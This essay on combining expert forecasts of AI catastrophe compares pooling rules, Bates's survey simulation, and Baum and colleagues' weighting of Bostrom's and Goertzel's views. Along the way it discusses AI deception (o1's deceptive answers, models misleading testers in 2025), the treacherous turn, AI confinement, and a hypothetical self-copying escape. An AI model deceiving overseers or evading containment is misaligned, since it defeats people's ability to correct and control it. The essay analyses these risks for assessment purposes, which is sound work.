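The two sides of the collaboration were closer about what AI would be able to do in the long run. Both thought it would probably surpass people at over 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

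Participants also gave the probability that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

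The rows do not add up exactly because they are medians. Most of the convergence in the last row comes from the broader definition of disaster. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics', but for the broader set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Rosenberg and colleagues treat the last row as evidence that much of the disagreement is about timing, which is partly true.

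A longer deadline did not always help either. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic's estimate was below every concerned participant's. Despite this gap, the question was not a good crux, because participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. If it happened, ten of the 22 would have become more worried about existential catastrophe, eight would have become less worried, and four would not have changed their estimates. Some saw rapid growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as proof that people had managed to control it. In expectation, learning the answer would have pushed the two groups further apart.

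### Differences in worldview

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement comes from beliefs that go beyond AI. This fits the precedents that each side found persuasive, which were slow change for the sceptics and the extinction of less intelligent species for the concerned group. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. This would explain why a METR test result could move the median sceptic when years of published argument had not.

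The evidence for a general difference in worldview is thin, though. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would be special pleading rather than a way of thinking. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past, but someone who predicts a break with it has to give a theory of why. If that is right, the same people might swap styles of argument in a debate where the sceptics predicted something new.

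A third reader replied that this doesn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. That may be a good reason to be cautious about their conclusions, but why the two groups disagree is a separate question.

The explanation would be fairly easy to test by asking both groups about unrelated disputes that also depend on long chains of reasoning. If the concerned participants again gave more weight to theory, the difference would seem to extend beyond AI. The institute lists this as a possible next step, along with measuring personality. The sceptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, but that could just as easily reflect their forecasting experience as their personality.

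Most of the sceptics were superforecasters and all of the concerned participants were specialists, so differences between the groups could also come from their training, their work or how the organisers recruited them. A study that included concerned superforecasters and sceptical AI safety researchers could begin to separate these causes.

### Whether the warnings have come true

At least one of the warning events from the interviews has probably happened already. The event involving deceptive AI could happen in several ways by 2030, one of which was a top laboratory publicly reporting that one of its leading systems had behaved deceptively. In 2024 OpenAI reported that a small share of its o1 model's answers had been deceptive, including some in which the model made up references. The worried experts had given the event a 66% chance and the superforecasters 32%.

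If the superforecasters had reacted as they predicted, their estimates of extinction risk should have roughly tripled on average. McCaslin and colleagues last surveyed them in the spring of 2024, a few months too early to test this. By then, two of the seven had already raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. News about AI may have persuaded them, but that survey had also asked them to think through sixteen detailed scenarios, and splitting a risk into cases can raise people's estimates without any news.

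I doubt that o1's invented references would have tripled anyone's estimate. The expert who suggested the event had in mind an AI that did something bad after its release, and a later investigation that found the act was not a mistake. Most of the superforecasters were probably picturing something similar when they said how much they would update.

The collaboration asked whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The answer is very probably yes, as AI systems have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. This result surprised both sides, but neither had expected it to change their view of the risk much.

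The METR question and most of the others remain open until 2030 or later. As the answers come in, the institute hopes to ask participants for new credences and compare these with the ones they predicted. People have little practice at predicting how they would react to hypothetical events, and there is little research on how well they do it.

Experts' answers will be harder to compare if the event is loosely worded. If an AI copies itself clumsily in a laboratory test, sceptics may say they had imagined a real escape, while worried experts may say this was what they feared. An assessor can prepare for this by describing both a typical event and the mildest one that would count, and asking each expert for a credence conditional on each.

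## Combining the experts' numbers, or deciding without combining them

Many of the questions that could bring experts closer together won't be answered until 2030 or later, and governments will have to make some decisions about AI before then. An assessor advising them may want to pool the experts' credences, which means combining them into one number by a rule. But different rules can give very different numbers for the same credences, and some decisions don't need a pooled number.

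### Three kinds of average

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the credences divided by the number of experts. For Bostrom's 0.513 and Goertzel's 0.1, it is 0.31. The median is the middle credence when the credences are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of experts is even. With two experts, the median is the same as the arithmetic mean.

For the geometric mean of odds, the assessor turns each credence into odds, multiplies the odds together, and takes the nth root, where n is the number of experts:

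pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

Bostrom's odds are 1.053 and Goertzel's are 0.111, so the pooled odds are √(1.053 × 0.111) = 0.342. As a probability, that is 0.342/1.342, or 0.25. Averaging their log-odds gives the same result.

The choice of rule matters more when the credences are further apart. Twelve people, including Carlsmith, gave individual estimates for Carlsmith's argument, ranging from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to at least 77% (Soares). The next table shows the pooled estimates, counting Soares's as 77%.

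| Rule | All twelve | Without Soares | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.2% | 11.8% | 18.8% |
| Median | 4.3% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

Removing Thorstad's estimate nearly triples the geometric mean of odds and hardly affects the arithmetic mean. Removing Soares's estimate lowers the arithmetic mean by more than five percentage points. The median changes little either way, but it also doesn't reflect how high the higher estimates are. If the five people above 5% had all said 99%, the median would still be 4.3%.

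### What each rule assumes

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean, partly because it keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean is a third for each event, or 100% in total. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for each, or about 97% in total. The medians are 25% each, or 75% in total. An assessor could scale the numbers up so that they total 100%, but then the pooled probability of the first event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

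The essay's other main argument is that the arithmetic mean is correct if one expert has taken everything into account, the others add nothing, and the assessor has no idea which expert that is. If Bostrom and Goertzel are equally likely to be that expert, the risk is 0.5 × 0.513 + 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.31.

The philosophers Dietrich and List write in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear pooling, which includes the arithmetic mean, may be justifiable as a procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth. They think geometric pooling can be justified as a way of getting at the truth. For a yes-or-no event, geometric pooling with equal weights means taking the geometric mean of the odds.

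One attraction of geometric pooling is that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter when new evidence multiplies each expert's odds by the same factor. Suppose Bostrom and Goertzel both learn something that doubles their odds of a catastrophe. The geometric mean of their odds then gives a probability of 0.41, whether the assessor pools before or after they update. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 0.47 if the assessor pools first and 0.43 if they update first.

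This objection to the arithmetic mean is weaker than it looks. Bostrom thought such evidence more likely than Goertzel did, so when it arrives, the assessor has a reason to trust Bostrom a little more. If the assessor adjusts the weights accordingly, the arithmetic mean is 0.47 in either order.

None of these averages is right when experts have separate evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50% on a claim, find independent evidence against it, and end at 25%. Each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against the claim, which makes 9 to 1 together, so the assessor should give the claim a probability of 10%. If both experts had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. Most experts on AI risk have read the same public arguments, so an assessor would seldom have reason to go so far outside the range of their answers.

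The rules also differ in how much an extreme answer affects the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, Riley gave a probability of 30% and Claire gave one in a billion. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 15%, and would be about the same if Claire had said one in a thousand. The geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability, is 0.002%.

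On ordinary forecasting questions, an extreme answer often means that the forecaster knows more. In a simulation by one reader of the essay, experts looked at the same developing evidence at different times, and averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities. Averaging log-odds also did better on real forecasts. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared pooling rules on 69 questions about world politics answered by about 1,300 people, and found that the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median.

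This result probably does not carry over to human extinction. A forecaster who gives a 0.1% chance that a minister will resign this week may have just read the minister's denial. Claire has no comparable information about the year 2100, and her number may reflect a strong argument or just a habit of giving tiny probabilities.

For decisions, the arithmetic mean has another advantage, because expected harm is proportional to probability. In the earlier example, a year's delay does 1 unit of harm and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would do 100, so the delay is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.01%. The delay gains a net 4 units if the first is right and loses almost 1 if the second is right, so someone who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right should choose the delay. The arithmetic mean, 5%, supports that choice,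 while the geometric mean of odds, 0.3%, would rule it out.

The arithmetic mean is therefore a reasonable default when experts hold rival views of how AI will turn out and somebody has to act. But a few careless answers of 99% can raise it a lot, so the assessor should check the reasons behind the highest answers before relying on the mean.

### Pooling the statements or the totals

When a risk has been split into statements, the assessor also has to choose whether to pool the experts' values for each statement or their overall results. Baum and colleagues averaged the two men's values for each statement and then multiplied the averages. With equal weights, the averages are 0.55 for containment failing, 0.65 for people failing to give the AI safe goals and 0.725 for the AI not giving itself safe goals, and their product is 0.26. Multiplying each man's values first and then averaging the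 two products gives 0.31.

The first method treats each man's answers as unconnected. There are eight ways (2 × 2 × 2) to choose one man's value for each of the three statements, and 0.26 is the average of the eight products. Only two of these combinations are views that either man holds. The other six, such as Bostrom's value for containment with Goertzel's values for the other two statements, average 0.24 and lower the result.

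To get 0.31 from the statements, the assessor has to change the weight on each man from one statement to the next. Suppose containment has failed and people have failed to give the AI safe goals. Bostrom gave that combination a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and Goertzel gave it 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. An assessor who began by trusting them equally should give Bostrom 0.54/(0.54 + 0.2), or 73%, of the weight on the last statement. Using equal weights for every statement ignores this change, which is the same mistake as multiplying unconditional probabilities when the statements depend on each other.

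But pooling the statements first makes sense if an expert who is right about one statement is not much more likely to be right about the next. For example, Goertzel might be right that a young AI would give itself away, and Bostrom that a mature one would keep its goals. Baum and colleagues leaned towards that combination, even though neither man holds it. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops a "premise-based" approach of this kind, in which a group pools its probabilities for basic events and lets these constrain the probabilities of whatever follows from them.

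The same issue arises when two experts roughly agree on the overall probability, as David Wallace and the software engineer did about Carlsmith's argument. Averaging their answers for each of the first five premises and multiplying the averages gives 7.7%, more than twice the product of either expert's own answers (1.7% and 3.2%).

That result might be an error created by the method, or it might be a good reason for concern. The two experts reached their low totals by doubting different premises, and if both doubts are mistaken, the risk is much higher than either believes. An assessor who gets such a result should ask what each expert thinks of the other's reason for doubt before choosing a number.

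### Bates's attempt to "dissolve" the risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a 2022 essay contest, pools estimates statement by statement on a larger scale. The Future Fund, the grant-making organisation that ran the contest, put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is invented. Bates argued that the risk is probably below 3%.

In one survey, 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts, gave their credences in six steps based on Carlsmith's premises, assuming that AGI had been invented. The average answers ranged from 57%, for AI growing powerful enough to disempower humanity, to 97%, for strong incentives to build it. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%, or 29.6% for the self-described experts alone.

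Bates thought these products were misleading because they leave out the spread of opinion at each step. He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to estimate whether humanity is alone in the universe. For each of the six steps, a computer picks one person's answer at random, then multiplies the six answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times.

A single low answer can make a product small, and high answers elsewhere can't make up for it, because no probability can exceed 100%. For example, multiplying four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% gives 1.3%. About 51% of the products were below 3%, while around 5% were at 50% or more. The products' geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which is Bates's headline estimate. He concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

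But Bates's own results contradict the 1.6% if we take the products literally as the risks in different possible worlds. A 5% chance of living in a world where the risk is at least 50% contributes at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% to the overall risk. The correct overall risk weights each world's risk by its probability, which gives the arithmetic mean, just under 10%. Bates did say that he didn't want to put too much emphasis on the 1.6%, and that the distribution of risks mattered more.

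The next table shows how much depends on the rule and on the order of work.

| Whose credences | Rule | Pool each step, then multiply | Multiply for each person, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Goertzel | Arithmetic mean | 26% | 31% |
| Bostrom and Goertzel | Geometric mean of odds | 32% | 25% |
| Bates's respondents | Arithmetic mean | 10% | 17% |
| Bates's respondents | Geometric mean of odds | 19% | 2% |

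The same 42 people's answers can therefore give anything from 2% to 19%. Answers near 0 or 1 have more influence than others on the geometric mean of odds. Many answers about single steps were close to 1, so pooling the steps raises the result, while many people's totals were close to 0, so pooling the totals lowers it.

The random draws also treat the steps as independent. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". His example is that AGI might come from copying a human brain, which could make it both possible to build and easy to align. People who gave high answers to some steps also probably tended to give high answers to others, since the arithmetic mean is 17% when each respondent's answers stay together and 10% when the computer mixes them across respondents. Bates tested a version of the model with some steps merged. Extremely low products became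 rarer, but the geometric mean hardly changed, so he thought the main finding still held.

A deeper objection is that the method treats disagreement between people as uncertainty about the world. As Lohn pointed out, a single probability combines randomness and ignorance. The survey did not separate them, so the draws cannot show how likely we are to live in a low-risk world. The 51% is a share of randomly mixed opinions, and it would have been higher if Bates had surveyed a few more people who were dismissive of one step, even though nobody would have learned anything new about AI.

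In one check, Bates replaced the survey answers with slight variations on Carlsmith's original numbers, none more than 1% away, and the results all came out close to Carlsmith's 5%. This showed, as intended, that the method doesn't create a spread where there is none. But it also means that if everyone gave the same answers, the method would find almost no variation between worlds, however little anyone knew.

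Bates suggests preparing one strategy for a high-risk world, in which people might give up much of AI's economic benefit for safety, and another for a low-risk world, in which they might treat AI more like the risk of a natural pandemic. This advice doesn't depend on the 1.6%. A strategy based on the average of the two risks might suit neither world. But governments have to choose some precautions before they know which world they are in, so it helps to find out which precautions look good in both.

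### Running the decision on each expert's numbers

Baum and colleagues give an example, confinement, in which the experts' separate numbers are more useful than their average. Confinement means keeping an AI in an environment where it can't exchange unauthorised information with the outside world, for instance by disconnecting it from the internet and shielding it from radio signals. As mentioned earlier, this measure affects two statements at once, making containment less likely to fail but perhaps making it harder to give the AI safe goals.

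Bostrom has favoured strong confinement and proposed a single international project whose scientists would be cut off from the rest of the world except for one carefully checked channel. Goertzel criticised that proposal and argued that an open project would be safer, because an AI that interacts with many people while it modifies itself is less likely to go wrong.

Their numbers help explain why. On Bostrom's numbers, the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals is already 0.9, so confinement could raise it by at most a ninth, to 1. Even then, confinement would reduce the overall risk if it lowered the chance that containment fails by more than a tenth, from 0.6 to below 0.54. On Goertzel's numbers, the chance of failing to give the AI safe goals is 0.4, so confinement could more than double it. In that worst case, confinement would reduce the overall risk only if it lowered the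 chance that containment fails from 0.5 to below 0.2.

The effect sizes in the following calculation are invented. Strong confinement cuts the chance of containment failure by a third and halves the chance that people succeed in giving the AI safe goals. In a second version, the developers put a large collection of human decisions and ethical arguments inside the confined environment, as Baum and colleagues suggest. Confinement then cuts the chance of success by only a tenth, instead of half.

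| Policy | Risk on Bostrom's numbers | Risk on Goertzel's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No confinement | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Strong confinement | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Strong confinement with data about human values | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Ordinary strong confinement would help on Bostrom's numbers and do harm on Goertzel's. It would lower the arithmetic mean of their totals from 0.31 to 0.24, so an assessor who looked only at the average would recommend it and might never notice that it could do harm. Adding the data makes confinement worthwhile on both men's numbers, so the assessor can recommend it over no confinement without deciding whose numbers are better.

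The choice depends mainly on how much confinement would interfere with giving the AI safe goals, so that is the question to research next. The two men's disagreement about whether the AI would later give itself safe goals accounts for 39% of the gap between their totals, but it doesn't affect the choice if confinement leaves that probability unchanged. Goertzel might dispute that assumption, since his argument for openness is partly about what happens while an AI modifies itself. On his numbers, confinement with the added data would still reduce the risk unless it raised the chance that the AI fails to give itself safe goals from 0.5 to above 0.65.

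The assessor should therefore first work out which choice follows from each expert's numbers, and pool the numbers only if those choices differ. If the choices are all the same, a pooled figure adds nothing to the decision and may confuse it. Suppose a precaution is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%. Wallace and the software engineer would both reject it, but pooling their answers premise by premise would give a risk of 7.7%, which would justify the precaution.

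The year's delay is an easy case for this rule, since it is worthwhile above 2% and both Bostrom's 0.51 and Goertzel's 0.10 are well above that. Baum and colleagues note that even a 0.1 chance of a major catastrophe could justify extensive regulation. But both totals are conditional on people building a self-improving AI. If the chance of that is only 0.1, the totals fall to 0.05 and 0.01, on either side of the 2% threshold. The assessor then has a reason to pool the numbers, and should try more than one method. Here, all four combinations of rule and order in the table above give between 2.3% and 3.2%, so the delay is still worthwhile. If the results had fallen on both sides of 2%, the assessor would have to defend one method or look for a different precaution.

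Another option is to keep a range instead of a single number. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the subject, covers pooling through imprecise probabilities alongside the usual averages. In its simplest form, the group's opinion would be that the risk is between 0.10 and 0.51. This summarizes the disagreement more accurately than a single number does, but it doesn't settle a decision whose threshold lies inside the range.

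With hundreds of experts, at least one will usually dissent, and a rule that requires unanimity would give that person a veto. In that case, the assessor can report the share of experts whose numbers support each choice and how much would be lost under each choice if the dissenters were right. Agreement among a few experts is also weak evidence if they leave out other plausible views. Baum and colleagues warn that Bostrom and Goertzel could both be wrong, and that allowing for other positions could move the estimated risk almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

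There is little settled guidance on when to combine experts' judgements. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* discusses this as one of the key issues in elicitation, and Baum and colleagues call for research on when a weighted average is inappropriate.

### What to publish with a pooled figure

If the assessor does publish a pooled figure, readers need enough information to calculate it differently. Most importantly, they need each person's answers to all the statements, grouped under a code for that person. Nobody can recover the individual totals from the averages for each statement. A reader who saw only the six averages from Bates's survey could calculate 18.7%, but could not discover that multiplying each person's answers first can give 2% or 17%.

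The report should also name the pooling rule, the order of work and the weights, and give the result of at least one reasonable alternative. For the 2017 model, it might say:

With the values chosen for each expert, the risk is 51% on Bostrom's view and 10% on Goertzel's. The average of these two totals is 31%, but averaging the experts' values for each statement before calculating the total gives 26%. All of these figures assume that people build a self-improving AI and that nothing deters it.

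If the figure is meant to inform a decision, the report should also show the probability at which the best choice changes and which experts' estimates fall on each side of it. For a minister considering the year's delay, it would be more informative to know that both men's estimates are above the 2% threshold than to know the 31% figure.

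## When the assessor's own opinion decides whom to believe

The pooled figures so far have given Bostrom and Goertzel equal weight. An assessor might prefer to trust one of them more, and the most tempting reason is that his arguments seem better. Baum and colleagues set their weights for this reason in 2017 and arrived at a risk of 0.25. That figure depends heavily on the assessors' own beliefs, even though it looks like a summary of the two experts' views.

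### How the assessors' views entered the 2017 model

Baum and colleagues' own views first affected which statements they chose. Goertzel disagreed with Bostrom on several points, and they used the three they considered directly relevant to the risk. They then placed these on a fault tree that two of them had designed earlier. The tree has no branch for an AI that starts with good values and loses them, so Goertzel's idea that AI values converge could only lower the estimated risk.

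Baum and colleagues also imputed all of the values for Bostrom and Goertzel, meaning that they filled them in on the two men's behalf. They tried to be faithful to each man's thinking, but they had to turn written arguments into probabilities. For containment, they decided the two men should be 0.1 apart, then settled on 0.6 and 0.5 for simplicity. They warned that many of their estimates could be wrong, even by several orders of magnitude. Because no probability can exceed 1, an error that large in either containment value would mean the right value was far lower.

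Finally, they set the weights by judging how plausible each man's position was. They gave Bostrom a weight of 0.1 on containment, 0.3 on whether people fail to give the AI safe goals, and 0.9 on whether the AI fails to give itself safe goals. Goertzel got the remaining weight on each. They thought an AI would probably misbehave long before it could deceive anyone, and that a system able to learn face recognition could probably learn human values too. But they saw no reason for all AIs to converge on the same values, so they sided with Bostrom on the last statement.

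With these weights, the three pooled values are:

- containment fails: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51
- people fail to give the AI safe goals: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55
- the AI does not give itself safe goals: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

Their product is 0.25. Equal weights give 0.26, which Baum and colleagues describe as similar. The weights still matter, but their effects largely offset each other. Compared with equal weights, the first lowers the risk by 7%, the second lowers it by 15%, and the third raises it by 25%.

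| Weights | Bostrom's weight on each statement | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Equal | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Third reversed | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.15 |
| First two reversed | 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.40 |
| All three reversed | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.24 |

An assessor who disagreed with Baum and colleagues about everything would therefore get almost the same answer as they did, while one who disagreed only about the first two statements would get 0.40.

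A weight also matters only where the experts' numbers differ. If Bostrom's value for a statement is B, Goertzel's is G, and Bostrom's weight is w, the pooled value is G + w(B − G). Moving the first weight from 0 to 1, with the other two held at the paper's values, raises the risk only from 0.25 to 0.30, because Bostrom and Goertzel are 0.1 apart on containment. Likewise moving the second weight from 0 to 1 raises the risk from 0.18 to 0.42.

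The imputed numbers therefore determine how much the weights can change the estimated risk. If Baum and colleagues had imputed 0.2 to Goertzel for containment instead of 0.5, the estimated risk would have been 0.12, and reversing the first weight would have raised it to 0.28.

That first weight rested partly on the observation that the AIs of 2017 were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. This premise has not held up well, since by 2025 developers and outside testers had found leading models deliberately misleading people in some tests. This does not prove Bostrom right, because the testers caught the models, roughly as Goertzel's side of the argument predicts, and nobody can count the deceptions that went unnoticed. But a weight of 0.1 would now need a different defence. Raising it to 0.5 would increase the risk only to 0.27, so the paper's total barely depends on this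 premise.

### Why agreement is a poor reason for trust

Baum and colleagues define the first weight as how much one believes that an AI would carry out a treacherous turn. The weight therefore measures confidence in Bostrom's claim and need not depend on his standing as an expert. If an unknown student had proposed the treacherous turn, an assessor who found it equally implausible would still have given it a weight of 0.1.

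Calculating a risk this way is fine as long as readers understand that the result is the assessors' own view, built from two other people's theories. The reasoning becomes circular if the assessors present the result as independent support from experts. People consult experts partly to find their own mistakes, and an expert whose weight depends on agreeing with the assessors can't do much to correct them.

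Suppose two assessors consult the same pair of experts, whose credences in a statement are 0.1 and 0.9. The first assessor starts at 0.1 and gives the expert who agrees a weight of 0.9 and the other a weight of 0.1. The pooled credence is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The second starts at 0.9, does the same, and gets 0.82. Both can report having consulted a critic, but the gap between them has only narrowed from 0.8 to 0.64.

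The problem gets worse if the assessor also uses past disagreements to judge an expert's reliability. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2006) imagines that you and a friend watch a series of horse races and disagree about who won. You start out thinking that you are equally good judges, and nobody tells you the results. If you were 70% confident of being right each time, then after twenty independent disagreements you should be about 95% confident that you were right more often than your friend, and you would conclude that you were the better judge.

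An assessor could do the same to Bostrom by rejecting his first two arguments, deciding that he is unreliable, and giving him less weight on the third. Baum and colleagues avoided this by judging each argument separately, and they gave him a weight of 0.9 on the third.

### Three views about disagreement

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of the assessor's problem, in which two epistemic peers, people with the same evidence and similar abilities, reach different conclusions. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), David Christensen defends Independence, the principle that when you decide how far to trust someone who disagrees with you, you should not rely on the reasoning that led you to your side of the dispute.

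His standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out how much each person owes, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first friend can't reasonably say, "The answer is $43, so she must have made a mistake." Without some other reason to doubt her, the first friend should become much less confident in $43.

Independence still allows people to hold firm in some cases. Suppose you and your friend get different answers, and you both say you checked them several times with a calculator. Two careful people would hardly ever disagree after doing that, so something odd has probably happened. You know you aren't joking or lying, but you can't be as sure about your friend. This gives you a reason to trust your answer more than hers, and you could have stated it before seeing the bill.

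Independence is a useful test for an assessor's weights. Baum and colleagues' reasons fail it, because an argument about whether AIs can deceive people is part of the dispute that the weights are meant to settle. A reason that would pass is Goertzel's experience as an AI researcher, which might justify trusting him more about how immature systems behave. An assessor could say so without knowing what he thinks about deception. Independence therefore allows unequal weights, but it doesn't determine what they should be, and Christensen says that nobody has a general formula for how far to revise a belief.

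Under Elga's equal weight view, you should estimate, before thinking an issue through, how likely you are to be right if you and the other person disagree, and then stick to that probability when you do disagree. If your estimate was 50%, you should give both opinions equal weight. Despite the view's name, the weights are often unequal, because the estimate can take the circumstances into account. If you already knew that your friend thinks badly in hot weather, and you disagree on a hot day, you can give her answer less weight.

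Elga thinks the equal weight view is hard to apply to disputes that involve many connected beliefs. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and much of ethics. If Ann sets aside everything they disagree about, she may have no opinion left about how reliable Beth is on such questions, so the view gives her no guidance. Disputes about AI risk often involve many connected beliefs too. But *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* points out that the equal weight view becomes trivial if we refuse to count anyone as a peer who rejects reasoning we find compelling.

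The 2017 case doesn't seem tangled enough for this exception. Baum and colleagues sided strongly with Goertzel on the first statement and with Bostrom on the third, so they did not reject either man's whole outlook. On Elga's view, if they would have counted both men as peers beforehand, they should have given more weight than they did to whichever one they disagreed with on each statement.

Thomas Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010) that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in some claim, but two peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they follow the equal weight view and split the difference, they end up at 0.8. It is hard to see how comparing two bad answers could make 0.8 reasonable. On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, what they should believe depends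 on both the original evidence and the fact that they disagree.

Kelly thinks that even people who are right should take disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof and shows it separately to several respected colleagues, each of whom says it is wrong. He thinks the mathematician should become less confident, because nobody can be certain they have judged the evidence correctly.

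On the total evidence view, the weight of 0.1 might have been partly justified if the evidence in 2017 did favour Goertzel that strongly. It would still have been too low, though it is unclear by how much, if the assessors had ignored the disagreement of Bostrom, who knew the subject well. The view may correctly describe what a person ought to believe, but it is hard to use as a procedure because each assessor will think the evidence favours their own reading.

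Christensen and Kelly disagree less about what a third party should believe than about what the two people in the dispute should believe. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2, and one peer says 0.2 while the other says 0.8. Christensen thinks an outsider who has read the evidence correctly should settle below 0.5, because the outsider's own reading agrees with one of the peers. The assessor's position is close to this outsider's. The example suggests that assessors may count their own opinion as one among several, but should not use it to decide how much weight the others get.

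This change can make the result depend much less on the assessor's opinions. Suppose Bostrom and Goertzel are each 90% confident in their own positions on all three statements, and the weights are the average of their credences and the assessor's. With the paper's opinions about the three statements, the risk is 0.26. An assessor with the opposite opinion on the third gets 0.22, and one with the opposite opinions on the first two gets 0.30. Using the same assessors' opinions alone as the weights gave results from 0.15 to 0.40.

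The independence principle remains controversial. *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) says that views requiring people to become much less confident after a peer disagrees have been received mostly negatively. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to the principle and defends a revised version. But an assessor doesn't need a principle that holds in every imaginable case. Readers who want to know what the experts think have a practical reason to want the experts' views kept separate from the assessor's opinion of the arguments.

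### The case for using one's own judgement

The best defence of Baum and colleagues is that someone who has studied the arguments has evidence that would be wasteful to ignore. One of the team had published research on AI confinement years earlier. If an assessor finds a clear mistake in an expert's reasoning, giving that expert full weight out of politeness would make the estimate worse. The assessor may also know something that neither expert took into account.

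Equal weights are also a judgement. An assessor who gives Bostrom and Goertzel 0.5 each treats their positions as equally credible and everybody else's as irrelevant. The result also depends on which experts are invited. With equal weights, adding a third expert with exactly Goertzel's numbers would lower the estimated risk from 0.26 to 0.20, and adding one with Bostrom's numbers would raise it to 0.33. Both changes are much larger than the effect of switching between equal weights and the paper's weights.

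Selection similarly influenced the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. One reader of the institute's announcement quoted the finding that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Weighting the remaining participants equally doesn't correct for who joined or who left.

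This defence works when the assessor has a specific criticism and shows it to the expert, who may have an answer. It works less well when the assessor just finds one position more plausible, because the experts have usually thought about the question longer.

Relying on private judgement is also riskier when several people can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Suppose five AI companies are each deciding whether to release a system whose true value to the world is −1. Their errors in judging that value are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Each company has only a 16% chance of thinking the release beneficial, but there is a 58% chance that at least one will. The company that most overestimates the value then decides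 for everyone, even if all five mean well. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position allow for their own fallibility and for others' disagreement.

### Weights from questions with known answers

An assessor can avoid judging the experts' arguments by testing the experts instead. The best-known method comes from the risk analyst Roger Cooke. Experts estimate quantities from their own field whose true values the assessor knows or will soon know. For each quantity, they give a low, middle and high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The assessor scores them on calibration (whether the true values fall in these ranges as often as the experts' percentages imply) and on information (how narrow the ranges are). An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration is below a chosen minimum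 gets no weight.

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose Priya and Leo answer ten questions. For Priya, one true value is below her low value, four are between her low and middle values, five are between her middle and high values, and none is above her high value, so her score is about 0.68. Leo is overconfident. His counts are three, two, two and three, so his score is about 0.002. Even if Leo's ranges are twice as informative as Priya's, he gets only about 0.5% of the combined weight.

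The method can be harsh when there are few questions, but it has done fairly well in practice. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used it. They calculated weights from most of the test questions and scored them on the rest with a measure that combined calibration and information. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

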